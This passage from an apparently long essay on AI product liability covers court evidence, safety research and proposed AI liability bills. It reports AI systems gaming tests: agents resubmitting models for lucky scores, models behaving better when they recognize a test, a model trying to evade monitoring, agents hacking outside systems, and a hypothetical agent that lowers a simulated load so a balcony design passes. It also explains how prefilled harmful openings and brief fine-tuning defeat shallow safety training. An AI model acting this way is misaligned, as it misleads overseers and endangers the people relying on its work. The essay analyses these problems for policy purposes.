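Evidence about a filter can pass these tests more easily than evidence about a model's inner workings. An expert can report that a filter missed 12 of 1,000 dangerous answers, and the other side can repeat the measurement. An expert who uses a new interpretability tool to argue that a model has no tendency to deceive may be unable to give an error rate, and a judge might exclude the testimony. The developer could then be unable to tell a jury about valuable work on the model's inner workings.

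AI has one advantage over most products in court, which is that an expert can rerun the event in dispute. The expert can put the woman's question to the same model a thousand times, with and without the cheerful opening, whereas nobody can rerun a patient's reaction to a drug. The test is possible only if the company has kept that version of the model and the court gives the expert access to it.

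### Safety training that stops after a few words

The cheerful opening is a plausible cause of the accident. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of a model's reply. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

Researchers gave 330 harmful requests to models that had received no safety training. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate dropped to 2.1%. The model seemed almost as safe as one with safety training, although its weights had not changed.

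The researchers then did the reverse to models with safety training, forcing their replies to begin with the first words of a harmful answer. As they supplied more of those words, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. The safety training was also easy to undo. Six steps of further training on 100 harmful examples raised one model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

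Qi and colleagues trace the problem to how developers train models. People who write examples for a model to imitate don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. When developers instead train a model by rewarding good answers, a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalized for what it would have written after a different opening.

On an ordinary test, a model with this weakness would get the same excellent score as one that stayed cautious through the whole reply. The cleaning company's 2,000 successes are therefore consistent with either kind of model.

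Researchers have since found ways to make the training last longer. Qi and colleagues made models more robust by training them on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signals of harm become clearer as a harmful reply goes on. The signals are easiest to read after the developer inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn, and might be used to stop a harmful reply partway through.

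This is a good example of how research into a cause led to better products. But a refusal that still holds at the hundredth token isn't necessarily deep in the broader sense, because the model could still fail on a danger unlike any of its training examples.

### Scores that rise without safety work

Developers often report results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. The researchers combined 12 ability tests into a single score for each model and checked how closely that score tracked the models' safety results. A correlation of 100% would mean that both ranked the models identically. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

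Some safety benchmarks correlated even more strongly with ability. The correlation was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 82.2% for a test of moral knowledge. But several bias tests had low correlations, and a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) had a correlation of −66.8%, so more capable models tended to do worse on it.

A company could therefore train a larger model, do no additional safety work and show a court a better truthfulness score. The score would still be relevant to whether the product was defective, because users benefit from a more accurate model whatever made it accurate, but it would be weak evidence that the company had taken care. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

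Their models are now old, but later work shows that developers can improve many safety scores separately from ability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to search for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination. The agents worked on small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Training with each method took about 30 minutes on one chip, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced general ability.

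For all ten failures, the top method improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then tested a leading method for each failure, and the improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all of a series of simulated conversations. But when the agents tried to improve only one benchmark, the gains did not generalize. The main experiments used three to five benchmarks for each failure and gave an agent no credit if any one failed to improve. A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, even though its average would be 60%.

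A plaintiff's lawyer could cite this work to argue that a safer design was cheap and available. The developer would reply that the methods worked on small models and that nobody had tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training. The approach also requires a benchmark, so it can't address a failure that nobody has thought to measure.

Chen and colleagues found 39 cases of cheating by the agents among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. A company could do much the same by running a noisy test five times and putting only the best result in its safety report.

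### Models that recognize a test

Test results are also weaker evidence if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that special training had reduced one model's rate of covert actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made the model more likely to recognize tests, and this recognition itself improved its behavior. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

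In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made a model more aware of evaluations. They also called for new tests that are hard for models to recognize. A developer that presents a near-perfect score in court should expect the other side's expert to ask how the developer checked whether the model had recognized the test.

### Judging research

A court that expected careful developers to do deep safety work would have to decide which research was worth doing, which even specialists find hard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. At first, one researcher's scores predicted which of two proposals another would prefer only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

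The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident in a judgment, agreement with researchers outside the pair reached 68%. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher had strongly preferred one proposal to the other. They estimated that other experts would agree with these preferences 77% of the time, though this figure covers only the clearer cases. The best AI model agreed 60% of the time.

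A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. The paper's schedule supports this, with 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. An expert witness would have weeks. Finished research is also easier to judge than a plan, but a court would often have to assess research that a company decided not to do, which might exist only as a plan. Each side could probably find a respectable expert to support its view.

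### Effort follows measurement

Courts can count tests more easily than they can judge research. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a stronger reward for the measurable ones draws effort away from the others. Their best-known example is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which may lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. An employer who cares about both kinds of task may do better to pay a fixed salary.

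Suppose a developer has ten safety researchers. Each one who runs tests prevents 1 unit of harm and saves the company 3 units in expected damages, because the results impress courts. Each one who studies the causes of failures prevents 4 units of harm but saves only 2 in damages, because courts can't see most of the benefit. The company assigns all ten to testing, which saves it 30 and prevents 10 units of harm. Assigning them all to research would have saved it 20 and prevented 40 units of harm. If courts gave less credit for tests, so that each tester saved the company only 1, the company would move everyone to research.

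The effect can reverse if one task makes the other easier. A red team that finds a strange failure gives researchers something to investigate, so rewarding the red team may also lead to more research. This is more likely if the company wants to find failures than if it wants a clean report for its lawyers.

Strict liability also avoids much of the problem, because a court doesn't have to measure the company's effort. The distortion is greatest where a defense depends on evidence of care.

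### The case for keeping records

Records can still improve safety. A company has to run a test to record the result, and it may find something it didn't expect. Publishing the result also lets outsiders notice mistakes. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the model's reported hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% within a few hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimates. Later that month, OpenAI (2026) corrected some of the model's health results because it had configured the tests wrongly.

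People outside the company could ask about these numbers only because it published them. Companies also publish unflattering results. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, OpenAI's launch material disclosed that Astra sometimes tries to evade monitoring, a problem the company had not solved.

Other records could reveal more about the depth of a company's safety work than test scores do. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers who follow the Code must give the people responsible for managing risks enough staff, money and computing power. Records of how a company allocated these resources would help show whether it had seriously funded research, though not whether the research worked. Kierans and colleagues recommend that developers also document the trade-offs they make between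 risks and other goals, and their reasons for making them. For the cleaning assistant, this could be a note explaining why the team launched the friendlier version without retesting it.

The argument for documentation is strongest when outsiders can check the records. Writing a report that stays in a company's files until a lawsuit may still lead engineers to look for problems, but nobody outside the company can correct its errors in time to prevent an injury.

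### Better evidence of depth

The most useful tests would be ones the developer did not choose. An independent tester could select the questions after the developer finishes the model, much as Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from their agents. Outside teams already assess models from different companies. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers six models.

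The tester should also control the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% on a set of puzzles with the tester's standard software and 99.9% with software that let it reuse more of its earlier reasoning. The puzzles measure ability and not safety, but safety results may also depend on this software, so a court should ask whether the test used the version that customers received.

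Testing the model under changed conditions would help to distinguish surface mitigation from deep safety work. An expert could repeat the cleaning company's 2,000 questions with the cheerful opening, in Dutch, or at the end of a long conversation. If the opening raised the number of dangerous answers from 0 to 600, the woman would have strong evidence of a defect. If the number stayed near zero in every version, the company could argue much more convincingly that its model was generally cautious and that she had encountered a very rare failure.

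A developer that claims to understand why its model fails could also record where it expects the next failures and let an outsider check. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents similarly had to describe each method before seeing its results, and the system then locked the description. Correct predictions about new situations would be better evidence of understanding than a high score on familiar ones, and an expert could tell a court how often the predictions had been wrong.

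These methods require outsiders to have access to the model, including old versions, and developers may resist for reasons of security or cost. If courts began to decide lawsuits based on a test, developers would start training their models to pass it, so the tester would have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly.

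## Evidence from other industries

If liability pushes companies toward filters and paperwork, older industries should show a similar effect. Economists have measured how lawsuits and insurance costs affected research in manufacturing and medicine. Most of them counted spending or patents, which are poor measures of whether the research was deep safety work.

### Moderate and very high liability

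In 1993 the economists Viscusi and Moore compared large American manufacturers using data from the 1980s. They measured each firm's liability by what it paid for product liability insurance, and its research effort by what it spent on research and development as a share of sales. Research spending rose with liability costs at low and moderate levels but fell at very high ones. They estimated that liability raised research spending by 15% at a firm with average liability costs, for example from 4% of sales to 4.6%.

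Causation could run the other way, because insurers may charge inventive companies more. *Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause*, a report for the European Commission by Alaimo, Alessi and colleagues, cites work by Viscusi in which firms with significant product patents had insurance costs 5% higher relative to their sales. Research spending also doesn't measure safety work alone, since it covers both faster engines and safer brakes.

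Another study avoids some of these problems. Galasso and Luo found that when American states reduced doctors' malpractice liability, medical device patents fell compared with other states, a result they report in their later paper *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024). Doctors who worry less about lawsuits apparently buy less equipment that reduces risk.

Other evidence is less favorable to liability. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* reviews the research and concludes that liability doesn't produce efficient levels of safety in practice. It also raises the possibility of a bias against unfamiliar risks, as Huber feared. In an experiment that Galasso and Luo describe, judges preferred an older product with well-known hazards to a new one with uncertain risks, even if the new one was safer on average.

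### Suppliers who left the implant market

In the 1980s the American company Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint, which contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's raw material. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had far more money. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) uses this episode to study a sudden rise in suppliers' liability.

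DuPont won every jaw implant case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Its total revenue from jaw implants had been a few thousand dollars. It stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and several other large suppliers left the market too. In a survey from the period, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

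Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants, which were the subject of the lawsuits. In an earlier draft, Galasso and Luo (2019) reported that implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others after 1990. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers, so a general loss of interest in implants is an unlikely explanation. Patents on the raw materials did not fall.

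In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability for implants they had no part in designing or making, and implant patenting began to recover four or five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they did not estimate how many injuries those devices would have caused.

They suggest that AI could have the same problem, since many AI startups would go bankrupt after a large claim and leave their suppliers to face the lawsuits. The comparison works best for a cloud company that rents computers to a medical chatbot startup. It is weaker for the company that trained the underlying model, because DuPont had no say in the design of the jaw joint, while a model's developer is responsible for much of what the chatbot tells patients.

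### Device makers during lawsuits

In their 2024 study of lawsuits against manufacturers themselves, Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Mass litigation over a type of device lasted about seven years on average. During that time, the defendant's chance of applying to sell a new device of that type in a given year fell by about 40%. The drop was about half as large for competitors that made the same type. Applications in other product lines did not fall, and applications for the affected type recovered around the second year after the litigation ended.

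Research didn't slow down. Firms became more likely to patent safety-related inventions during the litigation, and these made up a larger share of their patents. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported for devices introduced during and after the litigation.

This is fairly good evidence that lawsuits lead to safer designs, but the measurements are rough. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many people used each device. They identified safety patents by words such as "reliable" and "failure" in the title or abstract, so a new alarm would count as much as a discovery about why implants break. The increase in safety patents also disappeared when the litigation ended.

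Engineering explains only part of the long delay in new products. Firms also seem to have held back redesigns because a plaintiff's lawyer might use one as evidence that the old device was defective.

The study also found that public reports of device problems made lawsuits more likely, but reports hidden from the public did not. From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration let makers of certain medical devices report problems to a database that the public could not see, and it received 5.8 million reports. The finding supports the worry that AI developers who publish their failures will face more lawsuits. But if lawsuits helped make the devices safer, hiding the reports also made patients less safe.

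In 2008 the US Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Lawsuits over those devices became less common, and the remaining ones no longer slowed new products. Galasso and Luo think this may be because the surviving claims were more often about manufacturing errors than about design. If so, design claims are the ones that affect what companies develop.

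### Countries without the defense

None of these American studies isolates the effect of a state-of-the-art defense. Europe offers a more direct comparison, because Finland and Luxembourg excluded the development-risk defense while most other European countries kept it. The Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute, completed its study of the defense in 2004. Mondaq's *European Commission's Third Report on the Product Liability Directive* says the Commission considered the study when it reviewed the directive two years later.

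Alaimo and colleagues found almost no difference between the countries. Insurers asked manufacturers about exports to North America but not about exports to Finland or Luxembourg, and 94% of the producers surveyed took no special steps when selling in those two countries. Finland scored above the European average on most measures of innovation in 2002. The institute had expected the countries to differ. Fondazione Rosselli's 2003 presentation, *Study on the economic impact of development risk clause*, predicted that exporters would need extra insurance and would raise their prices.

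There was even less evidence about safety. The presentation had no information on any court case in which the missing defense had made a difference, so the researchers could not tell whether its absence had helped injured people.

These findings show very little about what would happen if all of Europe dropped the defense. In a hypothetical example, a company sells €1 billion of products a year in the EU, 2% of it in Finland and Luxembourg, and defects that nobody could have discovered cause €1 million of harm in proportion to sales. The company pays only for the €20,000 of harm in those two countries. A research program that cost €300,000 a year and halved the harm would save it only €10,000. If every EU country abolished the defense, the same program would save €500,000 and be worth funding. An AI developer that sells one model worldwide has just as little reason to change its research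 budget because of Luxembourg's law.

The legal differences between countries may also be smaller than they look. Italy has the defense, but injured people there can use older rules on dangerous activities that protect them about as well. And because liability depends on where a company sells a product, a Finnish exporter can still rely on the defense in most of Europe.

The researchers also asked producers what they would do without the defense. Of those who answered, 36% said they would spend more on safety research, 32% would look for insurance, 24% would stop or greatly reduce innovation, and 8% would change little. But only 24 of the 162 companies and trade associations contacted replied at all, so the group that would stop or reduce innovation is about six respondents. Producers also have an interest in keeping the defense.

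Alaimo and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the costs of abolishing the defense would be extremely high. That conclusion rests mainly on theory and on what producers told them, since they found no evidence that innovation had suffered in places without the defense. The most useful survey answers may be about what firms were already doing in response to it. 47% had told staff to keep up with the state of the art, and 27% had a formal procedure for following it. Both practices help firms learn from other people's research rather than do more research themselves.

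The study's theory is more relevant to AI than its data. If an industry is competitive, or if outsiders produce most of the knowledge about its products, the defense gives firms a clear target and a reason to keep up. If a few cooperating firms produce most of that knowledge, the defense rewards them for not advancing it. The defense also works badly for radically new products and for technologies whose performance improves faster than knowledge of their dangers. Frontier AI fits much of this description. The main exceptions are that the leading developers compete fiercely and that outside researchers discover many of the failures.

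Alaimo and colleagues suggested a different rule for such cases. A company would remain strictly liable for discoverable defects. For an undiscoverable one, it could defend itself by showing that releasing the product wasn't reckless and that it had done reasonable research to assess and reduce the unknown dangers. In the economic model, a similar negligence rule, under which a court expected the firm to do research, made research much more valuable to the firm. Alaimo and colleagues admitted that courts would find such research hard to judge, and proposed limiting their rule to very large claims.

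### Cars and drugs

Cars are the usual example of lawsuits changing a design. The Ford Pinto's fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could push it onto protruding bolts. Richard Grimshaw, age 13, suffered severe burns in 1972 when another car hit the stalled Pinto he was riding in. In February 1978, a California jury awarded him $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. That June, Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars to add a plastic shield and a better filler pipe.

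Ford faced pressure from the press and regulators as well as the jury. The magazine *Mother Jones* had exposed the problem in 1977, and the federal regulator had made an initial finding of a defect shortly before the recall. A federal rule on fuel leaks in rear collisions also applied to new cars from the 1977 model year. That rule can explain the safer tanks in new Pintos but not the repair of older ones, which it did not cover. The lawsuit, the bad publicity and the regulator's investigation came so close together that it's hard to say which did most to bring about the repair of the older cars.

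The effects of liability and regulation are also hard to separate in the statistics. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that liability adds little to the safety of many widely sold products, because customers avoid dangerous brands and regulators already set detailed rules. They cite one study that credits federal car standards with saving as many as 9,200 lives, and another that found safer car designs since 1966 had "a very large effect" on death rates. But lawsuits may have encouraged those designs too. The first federal standards took effect in 1968, the same year a federal appeals court held in *Larsen v. General Motors* that carmakers must design for foreseeable crashes.

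Small aircraft provide a cleaner test because a 1994 law ended manufacturers' liability for most small planes once they were 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012) found that accidents became less likely after a plane passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Users of an AI system might likewise check its answers more carefully if they could not sue, though a chatbot's user usually has much less control over the danger than a pilot does.

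Polinsky and Shavell add that, on average, legal expenses exceed a dollar for every dollar an injured person receives. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that a few studies of heavily regulated products could not support such a broad conclusion, and that lawsuits have value because they let injured people hold a company to account. Their first point seems right, because when regulation, publicity and lawsuits all increase together, failing to detect a separate effect of lawsuits is weak evidence that they had none.

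Even on Polinsky and Shavell's view, liability may be worthwhile where market forces and regulation are weak. Chatbots are very widely used, so their makers have reputations to protect. But Polinsky and Shavell concede that reputation is a weaker incentive when harm is rare, slow to appear or hard to trace to a product, as is true of many chatbot injuries. Chatbots also don't have to pass anything like the clinical trials that regulators require for new drugs.

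Those trials account for much of what makes drugs safe. Lawsuits have mostly affected the labels. Changing a drug's design means changing its molecule, which makes it a new drug that needs new trials and approval. But American rules let the maker of a brand-name drug strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, so lawyers usually argue about the warning. Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011) counted the side effects on more than 5,600 drug labels and found an average of about 70, with 525 on one label. Fear of lawsuits is a plausible reason for such long lists, although regulators also decide what labels must include. Doctors reading a long list may struggle to tell which dangers matter.

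Whether liability leads to a new design or a longer warning may depend on how well engineers understand the cause of the injury. Ford's engineers knew what punctured the Pinto's fuel tank, and according to trial evidence, several possible fixes would have cost less than $10 a car. By contrast, a chemist often can't remove a drug's side effect without losing its benefit.

### Credit for compliance programs

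Employers have been able to reduce their liability with procedures that may not change how they treat anyone. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work in the United States but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that employers responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Personnel managers promoted grievance procedures as protection against lawsuits before there was much evidence that courts would give employers credit for them, though courts later began to.

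Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) analyzed 1,024 federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated an employer's procedures as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether the procedures worked. Judges were most likely to do this when the employee had little power and when the legal claim required them to assess something about the employer that nobody could observe directly.

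Some popular measures appear to achieve little. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) studied 708 private employers over three decades and found that diversity training was among the least effective ways to get more women and Black employees into management. Making particular people responsible for progress worked better.

In many fields, American law reduces penalties for companies with compliance programs. Federal sentencing guidelines, for example, recommend lower fines for a convicted company that had an effective program. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, found little evidence that such programs prevent misconduct and argued that courts have trouble telling a serious program from a cosmetic one. Companies may then choose the cheaper cosmetic program, so society pays for the programs and also gets less deterrence.

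AI safety reports could become the same kind of evidence. A judge can't directly observe a model's tendencies any more than an employer's motives, and many people who sue AI companies have far less money than the companies do. But the rulings in Edelman's sample are old, and a judge's deference does not prove that the employer discriminated. Product cases also usually begin with a physical injury, which gives a court something to compare with the paperwork.

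### What is different about AI

Ford had to persuade the owners of 1.5 million cars to bring them in for repairs, whereas a developer can change a hosted model for every user overnight. Lawsuits could therefore lead to new designs faster in AI than they did in cars. A slowdown as long as the one in medical devices also seems unlikely, because a chatbot company that held back new models for seven years would lose its customers. But fast updates make it easy for developers to respond to each lawsuit by adding another filter, which the maker of a hip implant can't do once the implant is inside a patient.

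A language model is more like a drug than a car in that its developer often can't explain why it fails or remove one bad tendency without affecting others. Unlike a drug company, the developer can retrain the product in weeks without new clinical trials. But until researchers better understand why models fail, lawsuits seem more likely to produce warnings and filters than new designs. Deep safety work could put developers in Ford's position, with a known cause and a fix whose cost a jury could estimate.

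The small number of leading AI developers makes some of the evidence more relevant. Viscusi and Moore studied large manufacturers, so their findings may apply better to the biggest AI companies than to startups, for which losing a single lawsuit could mean very high liability. Polinsky and Shavell expect large firms to worry more about their reputations. But if those firms also control most of the knowledge about their models, their situation is closer to the one in which Alaimo and colleagues expected the defense to hold back research.

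The possibility of a catastrophe weakens every comparison with ordinary products. Viscusi and Moore measured liability by the price of insurance, and insurers can set a price only for injuries common enough to estimate. Alaimo and colleagues discuss mad cow disease, which spread through cattle feed containing meat and bone meal. Farmers had used such feed for about seventy years without apparent harm. The disease killed about 150 people and cost the livestock industry an estimated €90 billion, far more than the feed manufacturers could have paid. Moderate liability may well lead companies to do more research on everyday injuries, but that is little reason to expect it to lead them to research a disaster of that size.

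## Proposed AI liability statutes

Legislators have proposed many liability rules for AI, which differ most in what a developer would have to show to avoid paying. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the federal bills described here. Any that remain unpassed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

A hypothetical accident helps to compare the bills. An engineer asks an AI agent to make a balcony design pass a simulated load test. The agent lowers the simulated load instead of strengthening the balcony. The design passes, the engineer doesn't notice, and the balcony later collapses under the homeowner who hired the engineer. Researchers have known for years that models sometimes cheat on tests like this, and no available method reliably prevents it. The developer could have locked the file that sets the load, a surface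 mitigation. Finding a way to train agents not to cheat would be deep safety work.

### Protection for publishing documents

The *RISE Act of 2025*, which U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers immunity for errors their AI makes when licensed professionals use it in their work. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026. According to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*, a developer would qualify by publishing a model card and a model specification, and by telling professionals about the product's limitations and the ways it fails. The model card covers training data, test methods, performance and intended uses, according to VentureBeat. The model specification contains the system prompt and other instructions that shape the model's behavior.

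Senator Cynthia Lummis's office says in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the legislation would not give developers blanket immunity, because they would have to disclose information that professionals need. An engineer, for example, would remain responsible for checking a balcony.

The bill would nevertheless make even surface mitigation less valuable to a developer. In the economic model, a filter costs 5 and research costs 20. If the documents cost 1, a developer with immunity spends 1 in total, 6 if it adds the filter and 26 if it also does the research. Because it is immune, neither the filter nor the research saves it anything in damages. Its remaining incentive to do safety work comes from customers. Engineers who are liable for collapses have good reason to read the model card and choose an agent that cheats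 less, so disclosure might work better for them than for ordinary consumers.

Under the RISE Act, developers would have 30 days to update their documents after finding a significant failure, according to Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits*. A developer that reports the cheating would keep its immunity, whereas under ordinary tort law its report would give the homeowner evidence. However, a developer that never looks for cheating would have nothing to report under this rule.

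The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Senate Bill 3444, 2026) would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" if it published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report, and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer could also meet the publication requirement by agreeing to follow EU safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

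OpenAI supported the bill, and critics called it unusually permissive, according to PPC Land. One argument for such a shield is that no developer can insure against the largest disasters. But the exception for recklessness gives developers another reason not to investigate risks.

The bill has stalled in the Illinois Senate, which sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires independent audits of frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). That law does not let injured people sue over violations, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

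### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would make AI lawsuits easier by letting people sue in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product, or a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous". The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee in September 2025 (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025).

To claim careless design, the homeowner would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed when the developer sold or distributed the agent, a requirement that closely follows the Third Restatement. The locked file would qualify, but a cure for cheating would count only if one existed by then. The homeowner could skip this proof if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not define that phrase, but an agent that usually designs sound balconies is unlikely to fit it.

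The bill defines "design" broadly enough to include training data, training, testing and unexpected behaviors. If a rival had shown that a different training method halved the rate of cheating, the homeowner could therefore present that method as an alternative design. But the bill, like current US law, would not require anyone to start such research.

The strict liability claim could change this. It makes a developer pay for harm from a defective product even if the developer "exercised all possible care". The bill states the alternative-design requirement only for the careless-design claim, so on a literal reading, the homeowner could avoid it by choosing strict liability. But the bill doesn't define a defective condition, so a court might use the alternative-design test to identify one. It would have good reason to, because few lawyers would otherwise bring the careless-design claim. The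 bill would reward research on unsolved problems much more under the literal reading.

The relevant date is also unclear for warnings. The homeowner would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it, when the product "left the developer's control", but a hosted model arguably never leaves that control. A court could look at what people knew when the developer released the agent or when the engineer used it. The later date would give the developer more reason to keep investigating.

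Senator Durbin argues that his bill with Senator Josh Hawley would force companies to develop products with safety in mind by letting victims sue (Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) counters that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, objects that the bill's findings appear to rely on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided who was liable.

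### A model bill that limits the defense

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. They have no legal force unless a state adopts them. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would treat the most capable models as products. Section 7 would add a list of factors to a state's existing tests for defects.

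Courts would apply the factors in light of the state of the art at the time, but following the state of the art would not by itself defeat a claim if the model fell short of the listed practices on human control, safety protocols and testing. A developer that met every listed practice could argue that nobody knew how to prevent the cheating, and a court could accept that defense. But the developer could not escape liability by arguing that the agent had acted unexpectedly.

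Under Section 7, it also matters whether people could realistically use the product's controls. If the agent made 3,000 changes to the balcony design in ten minutes and the engineer had to approve each one, approval would take more than four hours at five seconds per change. The engineer would probably start clicking without reading, so this control alone would not protect the developer from liability. An alert for changes to the load would be much easier to use, but it would still be a surface mitigation.

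Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years. If records were missing, a court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case, without finding that anyone destroyed them on purpose. The court could make the same assumption about a developer that never tested its agent, because it would have no results to produce. The EU's disclosure rule is weaker in this respect because it covers only evidence a company already has.

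None of the factors expressly credits fundamental research. The closest is a requirement that a person have "a genuine capacity" to understand, direct and countermand the model. An interpretability tool that showed the engineer why the agent had changed the load might count toward this factor, although the considerations listed under it are mostly about approval, monitoring and intervention. Another factor is whether safeguards are reasonably robust against jailbreaks and against fine-tuning that removes safety training, and achieving that robustness might require better training methods. The list is also open-ended, so a court could consider a research program that isn't on it.

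The bill names filters, access limits, red-teaming and documentation, but not research into why models fail. It would therefore probably lead developers to improve controls and testing more than to increase research.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would leave frontier developers far fewer defenses, holding them liable for catastrophic harm even if they were careful and the model had no defect. The act defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

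A developer could dispute whether its model caused the harm or whether the harm was large enough, but evidence about the state of the art would usually be irrelevant. The limits of knowledge could still matter for released weights, because the developer would be liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes within five years of the release.

Deaths would count toward the 100 if they came from one event or from all of a developer's models over twelve months, so many separate balcony collapses could add up to a catastrophe. Research that reduced annual deaths from 150 to 90 would end the developer's liability under this bill, so the bill would provide no further incentive for research that reduced them from 90 to 10, though other laws would still apply.

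The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that strict liability gives developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. In the economic model, that includes paying for deep safety work, up to the limit of the firm's assets. The bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance, so that limit would remain. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts probably would not impose strict liability on AI makers under current law (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

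### Agents that harm outsiders

In 2026 AI companies disclosed several cases in which their models had hacked outside systems, including government websites. Hawley responded with a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that he and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced the bill by 1 October. At a Senate hearing that week, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so the bill's standard would do little to encourage research that might reveal one.

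Several Republicans at the hearing worried more about the US falling behind China. The Trump administration also opposes new rules, but not liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new regulation. Legal experts cited in the article reply that there are few precedents on who pays when an agent goes rogue, or on how careful its developer must be.

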